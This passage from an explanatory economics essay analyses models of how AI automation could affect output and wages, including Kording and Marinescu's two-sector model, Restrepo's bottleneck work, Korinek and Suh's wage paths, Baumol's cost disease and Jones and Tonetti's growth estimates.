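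Other work takes time that nobody can shorten. If a clinical trial measures whether patients survive for five years, it lasts at least five years. Kording and Marinescu's op-ed treats trials on human subjects as a slow-growing resource. That is right about the supply of volunteers, but moving workers into the physical sector doesn't shorten the wait for results. The wait doesn't necessarily limit how much gets done, because a thousand trials can run side by side and give a thousand results after five years. It matters more when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, and Amodei argues that a project like curing cancer may have a minimum duration for this reason.

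Law can reserve work for people even when it involves no physical effort. Suppose every building permit needs a human official's signature. The official can read and sign the file from anywhere, so this is intelligence work, but the law bars AI from doing it. Kording and Marinescu can represent such cases by capping the automated share of intelligence tasks below 100 percent. But in their baseline, intelligence tasks easily replace one another, whereas no amount of other paperwork can replace a legally required signature. The two-step task of Growiec and colleagues therefore describes the situation better.

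If the law requires a human official to sign every permit, the limit on output depends on what the official has to do before signing. A thousand officials who each work 1,600 hours a year can approve 1.6 million permits if each permit takes an hour to review, or 96 million if each takes a minute. The legal requirement can therefore be a severe bottleneck or almost none, even though the job is formally closed to AI in both cases.

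*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) bases a rival classification on this kind of checking. It separates tasks that firms can measure well enough to automate from tasks they can't yet measure, either because measurement is too difficult or expensive or because privacy rules and regulation prevent it. As machines take over more judgment, verifying what they did becomes the lasting constraint. By this standard, packing boxes in a warehouse might be easier to automate than setting a company's long-term strategy, since anyone can count correctly packed boxes but it may take years to tell whether a strategy worked. Kording and Marinescu's distinction would suggest the reverse.

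Finally, customers may want a person to do the work, and better robots wouldn't change that. Loudspeakers have long been able to fill a hall with music, yet people still buy tickets to see musicians. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make the same point about athletes, whose struggle and achievement are a large part of what spectators value.

The preference for a human may be weaker in other services. The economist Pascual Restrepo, whose paper Thompson and colleagues were discussing, imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human. His paper, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), therefore treats the "human touch" as something that extra computing power can make up for. This seems plausible where people mainly want a result, such as relief from anxiety, but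 much less so for a football match.

Amodei's list of factors that complement intelligence overlaps with these obstacles but has a different purpose. It includes the slowness of the physical world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. Missing data and complexity limit what intelligence can work out, rather than being sectors of the economy, so they would hold AI back even in purely virtual work. His human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials and people's willingness to change their habits. He expects the law to restrain even very capable AI, because an AI system that behaves as intended would not break it.

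Amodei's list doesn't separately include a preference for human performers, probably because he is mostly concerned with problems like disease, where patients care little about who discovered the drug. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, puts more weight on human imperfections and on existing institutions and laws. If that is right, forecasting how long the non-automatable sector will last partly means forecasting politics.

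### Work that people keep without holding back growth

None of these obstacles is enough to cause saturation, because work can stay with humans forever without limiting what the rest of the economy produces.

Take an economy with an output of 100, of which concerts make up 1. If concerts stay as they are and everything else doubles, output rises to 199. Now suppose the fixed activity is freight, and every other product is useless until somebody delivers it. If freight can't grow, output stays at 100, however productive the factories become. Freight is therefore a bottleneck and concerts are not, even though people do all the work in both.

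Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of possible bottlenecks are food, shelter, energy, infrastructure, science, logistics and security. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

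Work can fall on either side of this division whether or not it requires physical presence. A hotel needs staff on the premises, so it belongs to the physical sector, but Restrepo thinks the economy could grow without more hotel service. He counts science as a bottleneck, although much of it is intelligence work. Some of his examples are debatable. An economy whose courts can't keep up with its contracts, for instance, might have a serious problem. He presents the examples only as illustrations that depend on future technology and tastes.

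Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck also covers work that does not cause saturation. In the two-sector formula, physical work meets the definition at elasticities of 0.6, 1 and 2. At 1 and 2, an extra unit of physical work becomes ever more valuable, but output still grows without limit while physical production stays fixed. Supplementary work cannot cause saturation, and a bottleneck causes it only if the rest of the economy is a poor enough substitute for that work. In this formula, that means an elasticity below 1.

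Restrepo's own model has no saturation because he assumes that AI can eventually do all work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that computing power grows without bound. All bottleneck work is then automated, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power has better uses. Cost can also keep work with people, and much earlier. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that employing people will still make economic sense for decades even if automation costs halve every year. That people still do a job is therefore weak evidence that machines can't do it, and even weaker evidence that the economy depends on it.

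Thompson and colleagues add that changing tastes complicate the question. Restrepo's production function describes both how the economy makes things and how much people value them, and it assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles the value of output. But as people get richer, they spend more of their income on things like healthcare, entertainment and education. Concerts could then become scarce relative to demand, even if they are a minor luxury today. If people mostly wanted human company, it would be a historically unusual bottleneck in an economy with abundant goods.

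Growth can continue without AI doing everything if AI can do some set of tasks whose expansion lets output grow without limit. Tasks outside that set, such as playing football, can be left to people. But something other than work might be the bottleneck. Rare earth minerals, for example, could limit output even if AI did every job.

### Renaming the sectors

If robots take over much physical work, Kording and Marinescu would keep their equations but rename the sectors the "machine domain" and the "human domain". The human domain would contain only the tasks in which replacing people doesn't pay.

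Mathematically, output has a ceiling if the economy needs something that only people supply and the elasticity of substitution between that and machine output is below 1. This holds whatever the two inputs are called. Better robots move tasks from one domain to the other, which doesn't refute the model.

The renaming gives up much of the original argument, though. Kording and Marinescu based complementarity on the need for effectors such as arms and shovels, but a robot arm is an effector too, and it would now belong to the machine domain. The fact that nobody can build a car with pure intelligence does not show that machines need people to build one. The renamed version would need a new argument that haircuts, concerts and signatures are hard to replace with what machines produce, and that argument would rest more on law and taste than on physics.

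The size of the human domain would also become the main empirical question. The table applies the earlier formula to human domains with different shares of today's income, assuming that machines become infinitely productive and the human domain stays fixed.

| Human domain's share of income today | Output limit at σ = 0.3 | Output limit at σ = 0.5 | Output limit at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times today's | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
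| 10% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 89 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

With a human domain of 30 percent, AI has a large but limited effect at all three elasticities. At 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.6, the economy could grow a thousandfold before it reached its limit. Most people would find that hard to distinguish from the boom that AI researchers expect. Displaced workers could raise the limit further by moving into the human domain. If it employed 5 percent of the workforce, it could in principle grow twentyfold once everyone else moved into it.

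None of the surveys of physical work, computer use and telework measures the share of work in the human domain. A warehouse packer counts as a manual worker but may not stay in that domain for long, while a judge who signs orders at a desk may stay in it indefinitely. Kording and Marinescu's expectation that some work will stay in human hands is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much, so it is compatible with every row of the table. If the remaining work is mostly live music and hotel service, and Restrepo is right that such work is supplementary, the table doesn't apply, because that work wouldn't cap output however large its share.

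## The two-sector model of Kording and Marinescu, and what it says about wages

So far, we have mostly treated physical output as a single number, P. A model of wages also has to include the workers who produce it, because people who lose virtual work will look for physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu therefore give each sector a production function and let workers move between the two.

### Building the model

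The total workforce equals 1, so an amount of labor is also a share of the workforce. Physical output comes from machines and buildings, K, and from physical workers, L_P:

P = [mK^ρ + (1 − m)L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the CES form again, and m is the weight of machines and buildings. The exponent could differ from the one used to combine the two sectors, but in the baseline both correspond to an elasticity of 0.6. If K stays fixed, each additional worker adds less than the one before, as each additional cook would in a kitchen with four stoves.

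The intelligence sector consists of many tasks. AI does a fraction a of them, which is the automated share, and people do the rest. One unit of AI capital, A, does as much in an automated task as one worker would. Intelligence output is

I = [a^(1 − r)A^r + (1 − a)^(1 − r)L_I^r]^(θ/r)

where L_I is the labor in the sector, r reflects how easily intelligence tasks replace one another, and θ is the returns to scale. The powers of a look odd, but they only express that AI capital is spread evenly. If AI does a fraction a of the tasks, each of them gets A/a units of AI capital. Adding up (A/a)^r over those tasks gives a(A/a)^r, which equals a^(1 − r)A^r. The labor term works the same way.

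Automation raises a, and more computing power raises A. The two have different effects on wages, which is why the model keeps them apart.

Final output combines P and I with the same formula that gave the ceiling. Workers move between the sectors until the wage is the same in both. If an office worker would add more to output in a restaurant kitchen, for example, the restaurant can attract them with higher pay. Kording and Marinescu prove that only one division of the workforce equalizes wages, but no formula gives it directly, so they find it numerically.

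All of this requires AI to be abundant, in the sense that

A/a > L_I/(1 − a)

The formula for I holds only if each automated task has more AI capital than each remaining task has labor. Otherwise, it would make sense to move some people back to tasks that AI can already do.

### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Baseline value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital, K | 1.38 | 4.6 units for each of the 30% of workers in physical jobs |
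| σ between machines and labor in physical work | 0.6 | Estimates for US manufacturing |
| σ between intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Estimates for similar traded goods |
| Returns to scale, θ | 0.94 | Estimates for professional services |
| AI capital, A | 9 | Chosen to keep AI abundant |
| σ between the two sectors | 0.6 | Borrowed from US manufacturing for lack of a direct estimate |
| Weight of physical capital, m | 0.7 | Chosen to produce a hump in wages |
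| Weight of the physical sector, τ | 0.2 | Chosen to produce a hump in wages |

Some of these values are better supported than others. The returns to scale come from data on firms in an industry that does mostly intelligence work. The ratio of 4.6 comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where Korinek and Suh chose it so that labor would earn 66 percent of income in their own model, which is built differently.

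The value of 9 for AI capital is large. Since one unit does the work of one person, it represents nine times the entire workforce. That is enough to keep AI abundant until it does 90 percent of intelligence tasks, even if every worker were in the intelligence sector. Marinescu described the setup to Penn Today as a thought experiment in which "AI is not growing, but we have a ton of it."

Kording and Marinescu say they set the weights in the last two rows "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory." The simulations therefore show that wages could rise and then fall under assumptions that are not outlandish. They don't show how likely this is, and Kording and Marinescu write in their op-ed that "This isn't a prediction."

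### Why wages rise and then fall

In the first simulation, Kording and Marinescu keep AI capital and physical capital fixed and let AI take over more and more intelligence tasks. Their charts show wages climbing and then sinking. Solving their equations at the baseline values gives these figures:

| Automated share | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
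| 30% | 60% | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 93% | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 | 0.70 |

Output keeps rising as AI does more of the intelligence tasks, but the wage peaks when AI does roughly 30 percent of them and then falls by about a fifth. It still ends slightly higher than it would be with no automation.

Two forces produce this path. The scale effect raises wages because AI makes intelligence output plentiful, which makes physical work more valuable. Kording and Marinescu's op-ed gives the example of AI that handles a restaurant's marketing and food purchases, so its staff get more done. The reallocation effect lowers wages because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs that have no more equipment than before. Marinescu compares this to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

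At the baseline, the two forces fit into one short formula. The wage is the marginal product of a physical worker, which works out as

wage = τ(1 − m)(Y/L_P)^(1/σ)

The weights and σ are constants, so the wage rises exactly when output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. Between no automation and 30 percent, output becomes 3.9 times as large and physical employment 3.3 times as large, so the wage goes up. Between 30 and 90 percent, output grows by 42 percent and physical employment by 55 percent, so the wage goes down. (If σ within the physical sector differs from σ between the sectors, a third term appears, and the growth of physical output itself can help or hurt wages.)

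The gains from automation shrink in this simulation because AI capital is fixed. When AI takes over the first few tasks, each receives an enormous amount of computing power, and intelligence output jumps. Automating later tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly, while still moving people into physical work.

Other models contain the same two forces. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that, when tasks are complements and capital cannot accumulate, wages first rise and then lose the whole gain as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calls the forces a productivity effect and a displacement effect. In its baseline, where AI complements labor, the productivity effect is larger, so wages rise even though a growing share of income goes to capital.

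Kording and Marinescu suggest, based on the decline in routine office jobs, that information technology had automated around 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. At that level of automation, the wage in their baseline is 0.85, so nearly all of the rise would already have happened and most of what remained would be decline. This is more worrying than saying that wages go up first, and they hint at it when they note that past automation came with rising wages and that a strong decline could still follow.

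I would not put much weight on it, though, because at an automated share of 14 percent, the baseline puts nearly half of all workers in physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu's figure is 30 percent, which the baseline reaches when AI does only about 2 percent of intelligence tasks. The baseline is closer to the 44 percent of jobs that are in manual occupations, but nobody fitted the model to either number, and we can't use it to judge how close the peak is.

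### What changes the path

The hump depends on the physical sector's weight, and nothing in the data favors 0.2 over 0.35. With a weight of 0.35, wages rise at every stage of automation, from 0.58 to 0.71. Physical output then matters more to the economy, so the work of producing it stays valuable even when many people do it.

More physical capital also helps. When Kording and Marinescu double the stock of machines and buildings, wages start at 0.71, peak at about 1.10 and end at 0.94, so even the final wage is higher than the peak wage in the baseline. They point out that investors would probably build more anyway, because a kitchen or workshop earns more when plenty of people want to work in it. The assumption of a fixed stock therefore best describes the first few years.

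The hump in wages becomes much steeper if intelligence tasks are hard to substitute for one another. In the baseline, the elasticity between tasks is 2.2, so more of one kind of office work can largely make up for less of another. With an elasticity of 0.9, the tasks that AI can't do yet become bottlenecks, and the people who do them are in great demand. The wage doubles from 0.65 to about 1.30 by the time AI does somewhat more than half of the tasks. It then falls to 0.70, the same final wage as in the baseline, because the elasticity between tasks drops out of the formula once AI does all of them. Workers in such an economy would see years of excellent wage growth but could not infer from it where wages would end up.

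Changing the elasticity between the two sectors moves wages and output in opposite directions. The table shows the economy after AI has taken over all intelligence tasks, with all other parameters at their baseline values. The last column gives the level that wages approach if AI capital then grows without limit.

| σ between the sectors | Wage with no automation | Output at full automation | Wage at full automation | Upper limit on the wage |
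|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 4.4 | 0.70 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 5.3 | 0.43 | about 4 million |

When virtual products can easily replace physical ones, AI adds more to output, but physical workers lose bargaining power. If customers like a video class almost as much as a class at a yoga studio, the studio's instructor has to compete with something nearly free. At an elasticity of 0.9, wages are more than a third lower than they would be without automation.

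The last column reverses the ranking. Strong complementarity protects workers during automation and then holds them back afterward, since it also lowers the ceiling. (The figure of 4 million is not a forecast of anything, only a ceiling too distant to matter.)

### When AI capital grows

In the baseline, AI capital never grows, which sits awkwardly with the authors' own evidence that AI gets cheaper at extraordinary speed. Their second set of simulations fixes this. AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, and meanwhile its capital stock keeps doubling. Starting from 9, the three runs reach these values when the last intelligence task is automated:

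| Run | AI capital after five years | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 6 months, σ = 0.6 | 9,216 | 13.6 | 4.6 |
| Doubling every 24 months, σ = 0.6 | 51 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Doubling every 24 months, σ = 1.33 | 51 | 24.5 | 0.8 |

The hump disappears in the first two runs. Wages rise quickly and level off when AI capital doubles every six months, and rise more slowly without declining when it doubles every two years. Two years is roughly the pace at which computing in general has become cheaper. Wages therefore fall as in the baseline only if AI capital grows unusually slowly or automation is unusually fast, which makes the hump a considerably weaker warning than it first appears.

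In the third run, the sectors are substitutes, and wages do fall before automation is complete. Output is almost three times as large as in the second run, but the wage is less than half as high. Once automation is complete, wages grow without limit. If both economies keep doubling their AI capital every two years, the wage in the third run overtakes the wage in the second about seven years after full automation, though the timing depends on the units in which the model measures P and I. Workers of different ages could therefore reasonably prefer different economies.

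The plateau is easiest to see in the baseline after full automation, when the arithmetic is simple because everyone works in the physical sector.

1. With K = 1.38 and L_P = 1, physical output is 1.24 and stays there.
2. With AI capital of 9, intelligence output is 9^0.94, or 7.9.
3. Raised to the power −2/3, the two outputs become 0.865 and 0.252. Weighted by 0.2 and 0.8, they add up to 0.375.
4. Raising 0.375 to the power −1.5 gives an output of 4.4.

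Doubling AI capital once, to 18, raises output by 37 percent, to 6.0. The tenth doubling adds only about 1 percent, bringing output to 13.6, close to its limit of 13.9. Wages also level off, rising from 0.70 to 4.6 after ten doublings, with a limit of 4.8.

As AI capital in the model doubles ten times from a starting value of 9, workers' share of output also rises from 16 to 34 percent, while the intelligence sector's share of income falls from 54 percent to less than 2 percent. Most of the income ends up with the owners of machines and buildings.

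### Korinek and Suh's wage paths

Korinek and Suh had already found that wages can rise and then fall in a model without a protected physical sector. They rank all the tasks people do by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Machines become able to do the least demanding tasks first, and either machines or people can do a task once it is automated. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

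If capital stays fixed, wages in Kording and Marinescu's model first rise and then fall as automation advances. With their starting values, wages peak when machines can do about 58 percent of tasks. Their simulations start at 61 percent, so further automation lowers wages from the start unless capital grows too. At 82 percent, so few tasks are left for people that some have to return to work that machines also do. From then on, a worker earns no more than a machine, and the wage is 0.5, down from about 1.4 at the start. Their abundance condition would fail at this same point.

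Capital does grow in the full simulations, and what happens to wages depends on which is faster.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
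| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do everything people can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later overview of these scenarios, stresses that the outcome depends on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI advances.

In both models, automation makes labor less scarce while capital makes it more valuable, and wages depend on which effect is stronger. The models differ in what happens once automation has gone as far as it can. In Kording and Marinescu's model, when AI has taken over the whole intelligence sector, people still have the physical sector to themselves, so adding more AI keeps raising their wages, up to a limit. In Korinek and Suh's model, when machines can do everything, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages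 stay at the level of a machine's earnings. Korinek and Suh's scenario with a long tail of human tasks comes closest to Kording and Marinescu's view. The disagreement about long-run wages is therefore mostly about whether a human sector survives, and knowing the elasticities would not settle it.

Korinek and Suh also consider an input that neither people nor machines can produce more of, such as rare minerals. If this input earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because capital stops growing fast enough to keep labor scarce. But if machines also automate research, technology can improve so quickly that wages take off again. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so we don't know which would be stronger.

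### A warning sign in the employment figures

The wage formula implies, for any choice of weights, that automation can lower wages in the model only if the intelligence sector's share of employment falls. The wage falls only if the number of physical workers grows faster than output. Automation raises output as long as AI is abundant, so the number of physical workers would have to rise, and those workers would have to come from the intelligence sector.

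Kording and Marinescu's op-ed in the newsletter Transformer reverses this condition: it states that wages can't fall unless the share of workers in intelligence jobs rises. The working paper, Kording's blog post and the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* all give it correctly. Readers who relied on the op-ed would watch for a rising share, when the warning sign is a falling one.

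Even the correct version is better at ruling out downward pressure on wages than at warning of it. If intelligence employment holds steady, automation is not pushing wages down, but if it falls, wages may rise or fall. In the baseline, the intelligence sector's share of employment drops from 82 percent to 40 percent while wages are still rising.

Kording and Marinescu offer two sharper conditions, which also use data on output and income. Suppose automation increases physical employment by 10 percent and the intelligence sector earns half of all income. Wages then certainly fall if intelligence output grows by less than 10 percent, and certainly rise if it grows by more than about 20 percent. Between those figures, the conditions don't determine whether wages rise or fall. The measurements needed to apply them do not exist yet. Kording and Marinescu think early research on firms that use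 AI suggests that the share of physical workers has so far changed little or even declined, which would mean that automation is still raising wages.

### Does the model ignore falling prices?

A commenter on Kording's post argued that the wage curve is the wrong thing to look at. AI takes over an industry because it is cheaper, so the industry's prices fall, and what matters to people is how much their pay can buy.

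Purchasing power is what matters, and the model's wage already measures it. The wage is the extra output that one more worker produces, counted in units of the final product. If someone's pay falls from $100 to $90 while the price of everything they buy falls by 20 percent, they can buy 12.5 percent more than before, and their wage in the model would be higher. When the baseline wage drops from 0.87 to 0.70, workers can buy about a fifth less, even after accounting for the lower prices that cheap AI brings.

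The objection is still partly right, because the model's average wage doesn't show how gains differ between households. The model has a single final product, so everyone consumes the same mix of virtual and physical things. In reality, a family that spends most of its income on rent and child care would gain less from cheap software than one that spends a lot on tutoring and legal advice. The average wage also leaves out income from capital, so a worker with a large pension fund could do well while wages fall.

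### Policies

Kording and Marinescu favor slowing automation somewhat and using the time to invest in the physical sector. They suggest subsidizing industries such as construction and hospitality. Marinescu told Penn Today that if people move toward in-person work, they will need buildings such as coffee shops and restaurants.

The simulations support the investment half of this proposal better than the other half. Doubling physical capital raises both wages and output at every stage shown above. Stopping automation at the baseline's wage peak would keep the wage at 0.87 instead of 0.70, but output would be 3.0 instead of 4.4. Letting automation continue and paying workers the 0.17 difference would take only about an eighth of the extra 1.4 or so in output, if the government could collect and distribute the money. And if AI capital doubles even every two years, wages don't fall in the baseline.

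Korinek and Suh find a similar trade-off when a government sets the pace of automation to maximize wage growth. In their 20-year scenario, the government would start to intervene around year 14. Wages would then grow steadily instead of collapsing, but the economy would lose a little of its potential output at first and eventually almost all of it.

Kording and Marinescu explain why a tax on AI to slow automation would be hard to design. Replacing workers with AI tends to lower wages, whereas using more AI for tasks it already does raises them. A tax on computing power would discourage both. To tax only the first, a tax collector would have to know whether a company's new servers were answering emails that people used to answer or improving the answers AI already wrote.

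Kording and Marinescu also propose protecting the complementarity between the sectors, for example by taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services while automation is under way. Their op-ed adds that policymakers might require human labor in some parts of the economy. Lower substitutability raises wages at full automation, from 0.70 to 0.81 if σ falls from 0.6 to 0.5. But it cuts output right away and more than halves the level that wages can eventually reach. Such a policy would therefore have to end on time, and taxes and regulations that protect a particular group of workers often don't.

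For workers who lose out in the transition, the paper suggests wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced people who take a worse-paid job. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) develops this into two programs that together are meant to work whether job losses are brief or lasting. AI Adjustment Insurance would combine wage insurance with longer unemployment benefits and retraining for people displaced by AI. A Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash, financed by a tax on the digital sector, and could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. Marinescu sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, according to the podcast High Variance.

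The Digital Dividend fits oddly with saturation. In the baseline, the intelligence sector's income shrinks from about 2.3 to 0.2 as AI capital doubles ten times after full automation, even though total output triples. A tax on that sector would raise less and less money as AI became more abundant. Machines, buildings and land would be a more durable tax base if the two sectors are strong complements.

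### What the model leaves out

All workers in the model are identical and change jobs instantly at no cost. A copywriter who loses a job on Monday can be a plumber on Tuesday and earn the same as every other plumber. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that real job changes are slow and expensive, so many people could lose income for years even if the average wage rises. Highly paid office workers would probably lose the most, because they would give up the value of their training when they moved.

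The model also assumes that competition forces employers to pay workers their full marginal product. Where employers have the power to pay less, wages would be lower than the simulations show. If that power differs between virtual and physical jobs, it would also affect how many people move between them.

The model includes innovation only indirectly. New kinds of office work that need people lower the automated share, and better algorithms raise AI capital. Kording and Marinescu argue that this captures the main effects, which is probably true for the intelligence sector. But the simulations hold the productivity of physical work constant, so they leave out any invention that would let a plumber or an excavator do more in a day.

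## How the economy grows when one sector lags behind

In practice, the physical sector grows too, as firms build kitchens and buy cranes, the workforce expands a little, and engineers design better excavators. If physical output grows slowly, the ceiling on total output rises slowly with it. AI can still cause a boom, but as output approaches the ceiling, growth falls to near the physical sector's rate.

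### Growth as a weighted average

In a competitive economy, a sector's share of income also measures how strongly total output responds to it. If the intelligence sector earns half of all income, 1 percent more intelligence output raises total output by half a percent. The economy's growth rate is therefore an average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their income shares:

g = s_P × g_P + s_I × g_I

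Here g_P and g_I are the growth rates of physical and intelligence output, and s_P and s_I are the income shares, which add up to 1. Statistical offices calculate real GDP growth in much the same way, weighting each product's growth by its current share of spending.

With complements, the intelligence sector's share shrinks as its output outgrows physical output, because its price falls by more than its quantity rises. If the CES function has equal weights, the ratio of the shares is

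s_I/s_P = (I/P)^ρ

where ρ is negative for complements.

Suppose σ is 0.6, both sectors start at the same size, intelligence output doubles every year and physical output grows by 2 percent a year. The rule uses continuously compounded rates, and on that basis doubling every year is 69 percent growth. The economy initially grows at half of 69 percent plus half of 2 percent, or about 36 percent.

| Years | Intelligence sector's income share | Growth at σ = 0.6 | Output at σ = 0.6 | Growth at σ = 0.9 |
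|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36% | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 39% | 28% | 1.4 | 34% |
| 5 | 10% | 8.5% | 2.7 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.4 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 4.2 | 14% |

In this example, intelligence output doubles every year. After ten years it is about a thousand times as large as at the start, but at σ = 0.6 the intelligence sector earns only about 1 percent of income, so the next doubling adds less than one percentage point to economic growth.

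Faster AI progress makes the boom steeper and shorter. If intelligence output doubled every six months, growth would start at 70 percent a year but fall to 3.4 percent after five years, well below the 8.5 percent in the table. The total gain would be the same because the ceiling would not change. The elasticity has a much larger effect on how long the boom lasts. At σ = 0.9, the economy still grows by 24 percent a year after a decade, and at σ = 1 it grows by 36 percent a year forever.

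Physical growth of 2 percent is probably too low for the boom years, because an economy whose output has nearly tripled can build many more machines and workshops. But the physical sector's growth is likewise a weighted average of the growth of its equipment and its workforce, and if these are also complements, workforce growth eventually determines how fast the sector grows.

### Baumol's cost disease

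William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, with factories rather than AI as the sector that improves. Suppose a factory worker makes one chair an hour, a barber gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. A haircut then costs as much as half a chair. If better machines let the factory worker make two chairs an hour and the wage doubles to $40, the barbershop has to pay $40 as well or lose its barbers. A haircut now costs as much as a whole chair, although barbers work as they did before.

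If people keep wanting haircuts, they spend a growing share of their income on them, and economic growth depends more and more on an activity that doesn't improve. Economists call this the cost disease, though nobody in the example is poorer. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

Computers fit the pattern. Their share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti, even though computing power has grown enormously.

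By this logic, US growth should have slowed long ago, as income moved away from the things that machines do well. Instead, it has stayed near 2 percent a year. One explanation is that machines kept taking over new tasks, which raised the fast-improving part's share of the economy as quickly as the cost disease lowered it.

Aghion and colleagues develop this idea from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, in which σ between tasks is 1. In that model, capital's share of income equals α, the importance of the tasks that machines perform. Income per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is now the growth rate of technology. If g is 1 percent, raising α from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5 to 2 percent. Automation since the Industrial Revolution should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share, but both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

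This conflict disappears when tasks are complementary. Capital's share falls as machines become more plentiful in the tasks they already do, but rises as machines take over tasks from people. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the two effects can cancel out, and both growth and capital's share stay constant while automation gets ever closer to complete.

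The economy grows because people concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks in a year, the same workforce can spend more hours on each task that is left, and the effective amount of labor rises by x/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.3, machines need to take over only 1.4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year to sustain 2 percent growth.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, this source of growth runs out once AI does all the work in the intelligence sector. After that, growth can stay high in the long run only if physical work improves quickly or machines start taking over physical tasks too.

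### How much past growth depended on automating new tasks

Jones and Tonetti try to measure these forces in US data. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes in the following years, because machines improve faster than people do. Growth in total factor productivity is then

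baseline growth + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where baseline growth combines people's own improvement at their tasks with miscellaneous other sources.

The March 2026 version of the paper reports that productivity in the private business sector grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and that capital earned 35 percent of income on average. It puts baseline growth at no more than −0.1 percent a year and finds that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 and subtracting 0.1 gives about 1.2 percent, which matches the productivity growth rate.

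People got no better at their work in seventy years, which may seem odd. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without computers, a college graduate today would not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate of 1950. The comparison leaves out the effects of longer schooling, which the official productivity figures already take into account.

The equation also explains why freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have removed 87 percent of later productivity growth. If machines had improved only at their old tasks, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42 percent. Multiplied by a share that small, an advantage of 3.6 points a year adds almost nothing to growth. This is the closest thing to a historical test of what happens when machines keep improving at a fixed set of tasks, although the result is calculated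 from a model, not observed.

The number's reliability depends mostly on ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss from freezing automation is still at least 57 percent, and with σ at 0.5 it exceeds 100 percent, which means that productivity would have fallen. But if ChatGPT's estimate is double the true speed, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and little of the result remains. In an earlier draft, from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the minimum advantage at 5 points and found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all productivity growth.

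### Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output goes to research, which produces ideas. The ideas make machines much better and people slightly better at their tasks, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and more goes to research. Because research uses ordinary output, automation speeds up the production of ideas along with everything else. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and assume that ideas get harder to find as they accumulate.

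Past data can't reveal whether machines will eventually do every task, so they simulate three possibilities.

| Long-run case | What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete automation | 3% of tasks stay human forever | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year |
| Baseline | Human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear | Settles at about 36% | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
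| Full automation | Machines do everything after a finite time | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

Incomplete automation is the case closest to intelligence saturation. Machines become infinitely productive at 97 percent of tasks, yet growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the other 3 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is half a percent a year.

In the baseline case, the outcome depends on Φ (phi), a number that measures how strongly automation and research reinforce each other.

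1. The stock of ideas eventually grows by a third of a percent.
2. For every 1 percent more ideas, machines become about 4.1 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive.
3. Given capital's share of income, and the extra machines that a richer economy builds, 1 percent more ideas raises income by about 2.86 percent.
4. A third of 2.86 is 0.95, so the original 1 percent has produced another 0.95 percent, which is Φ.

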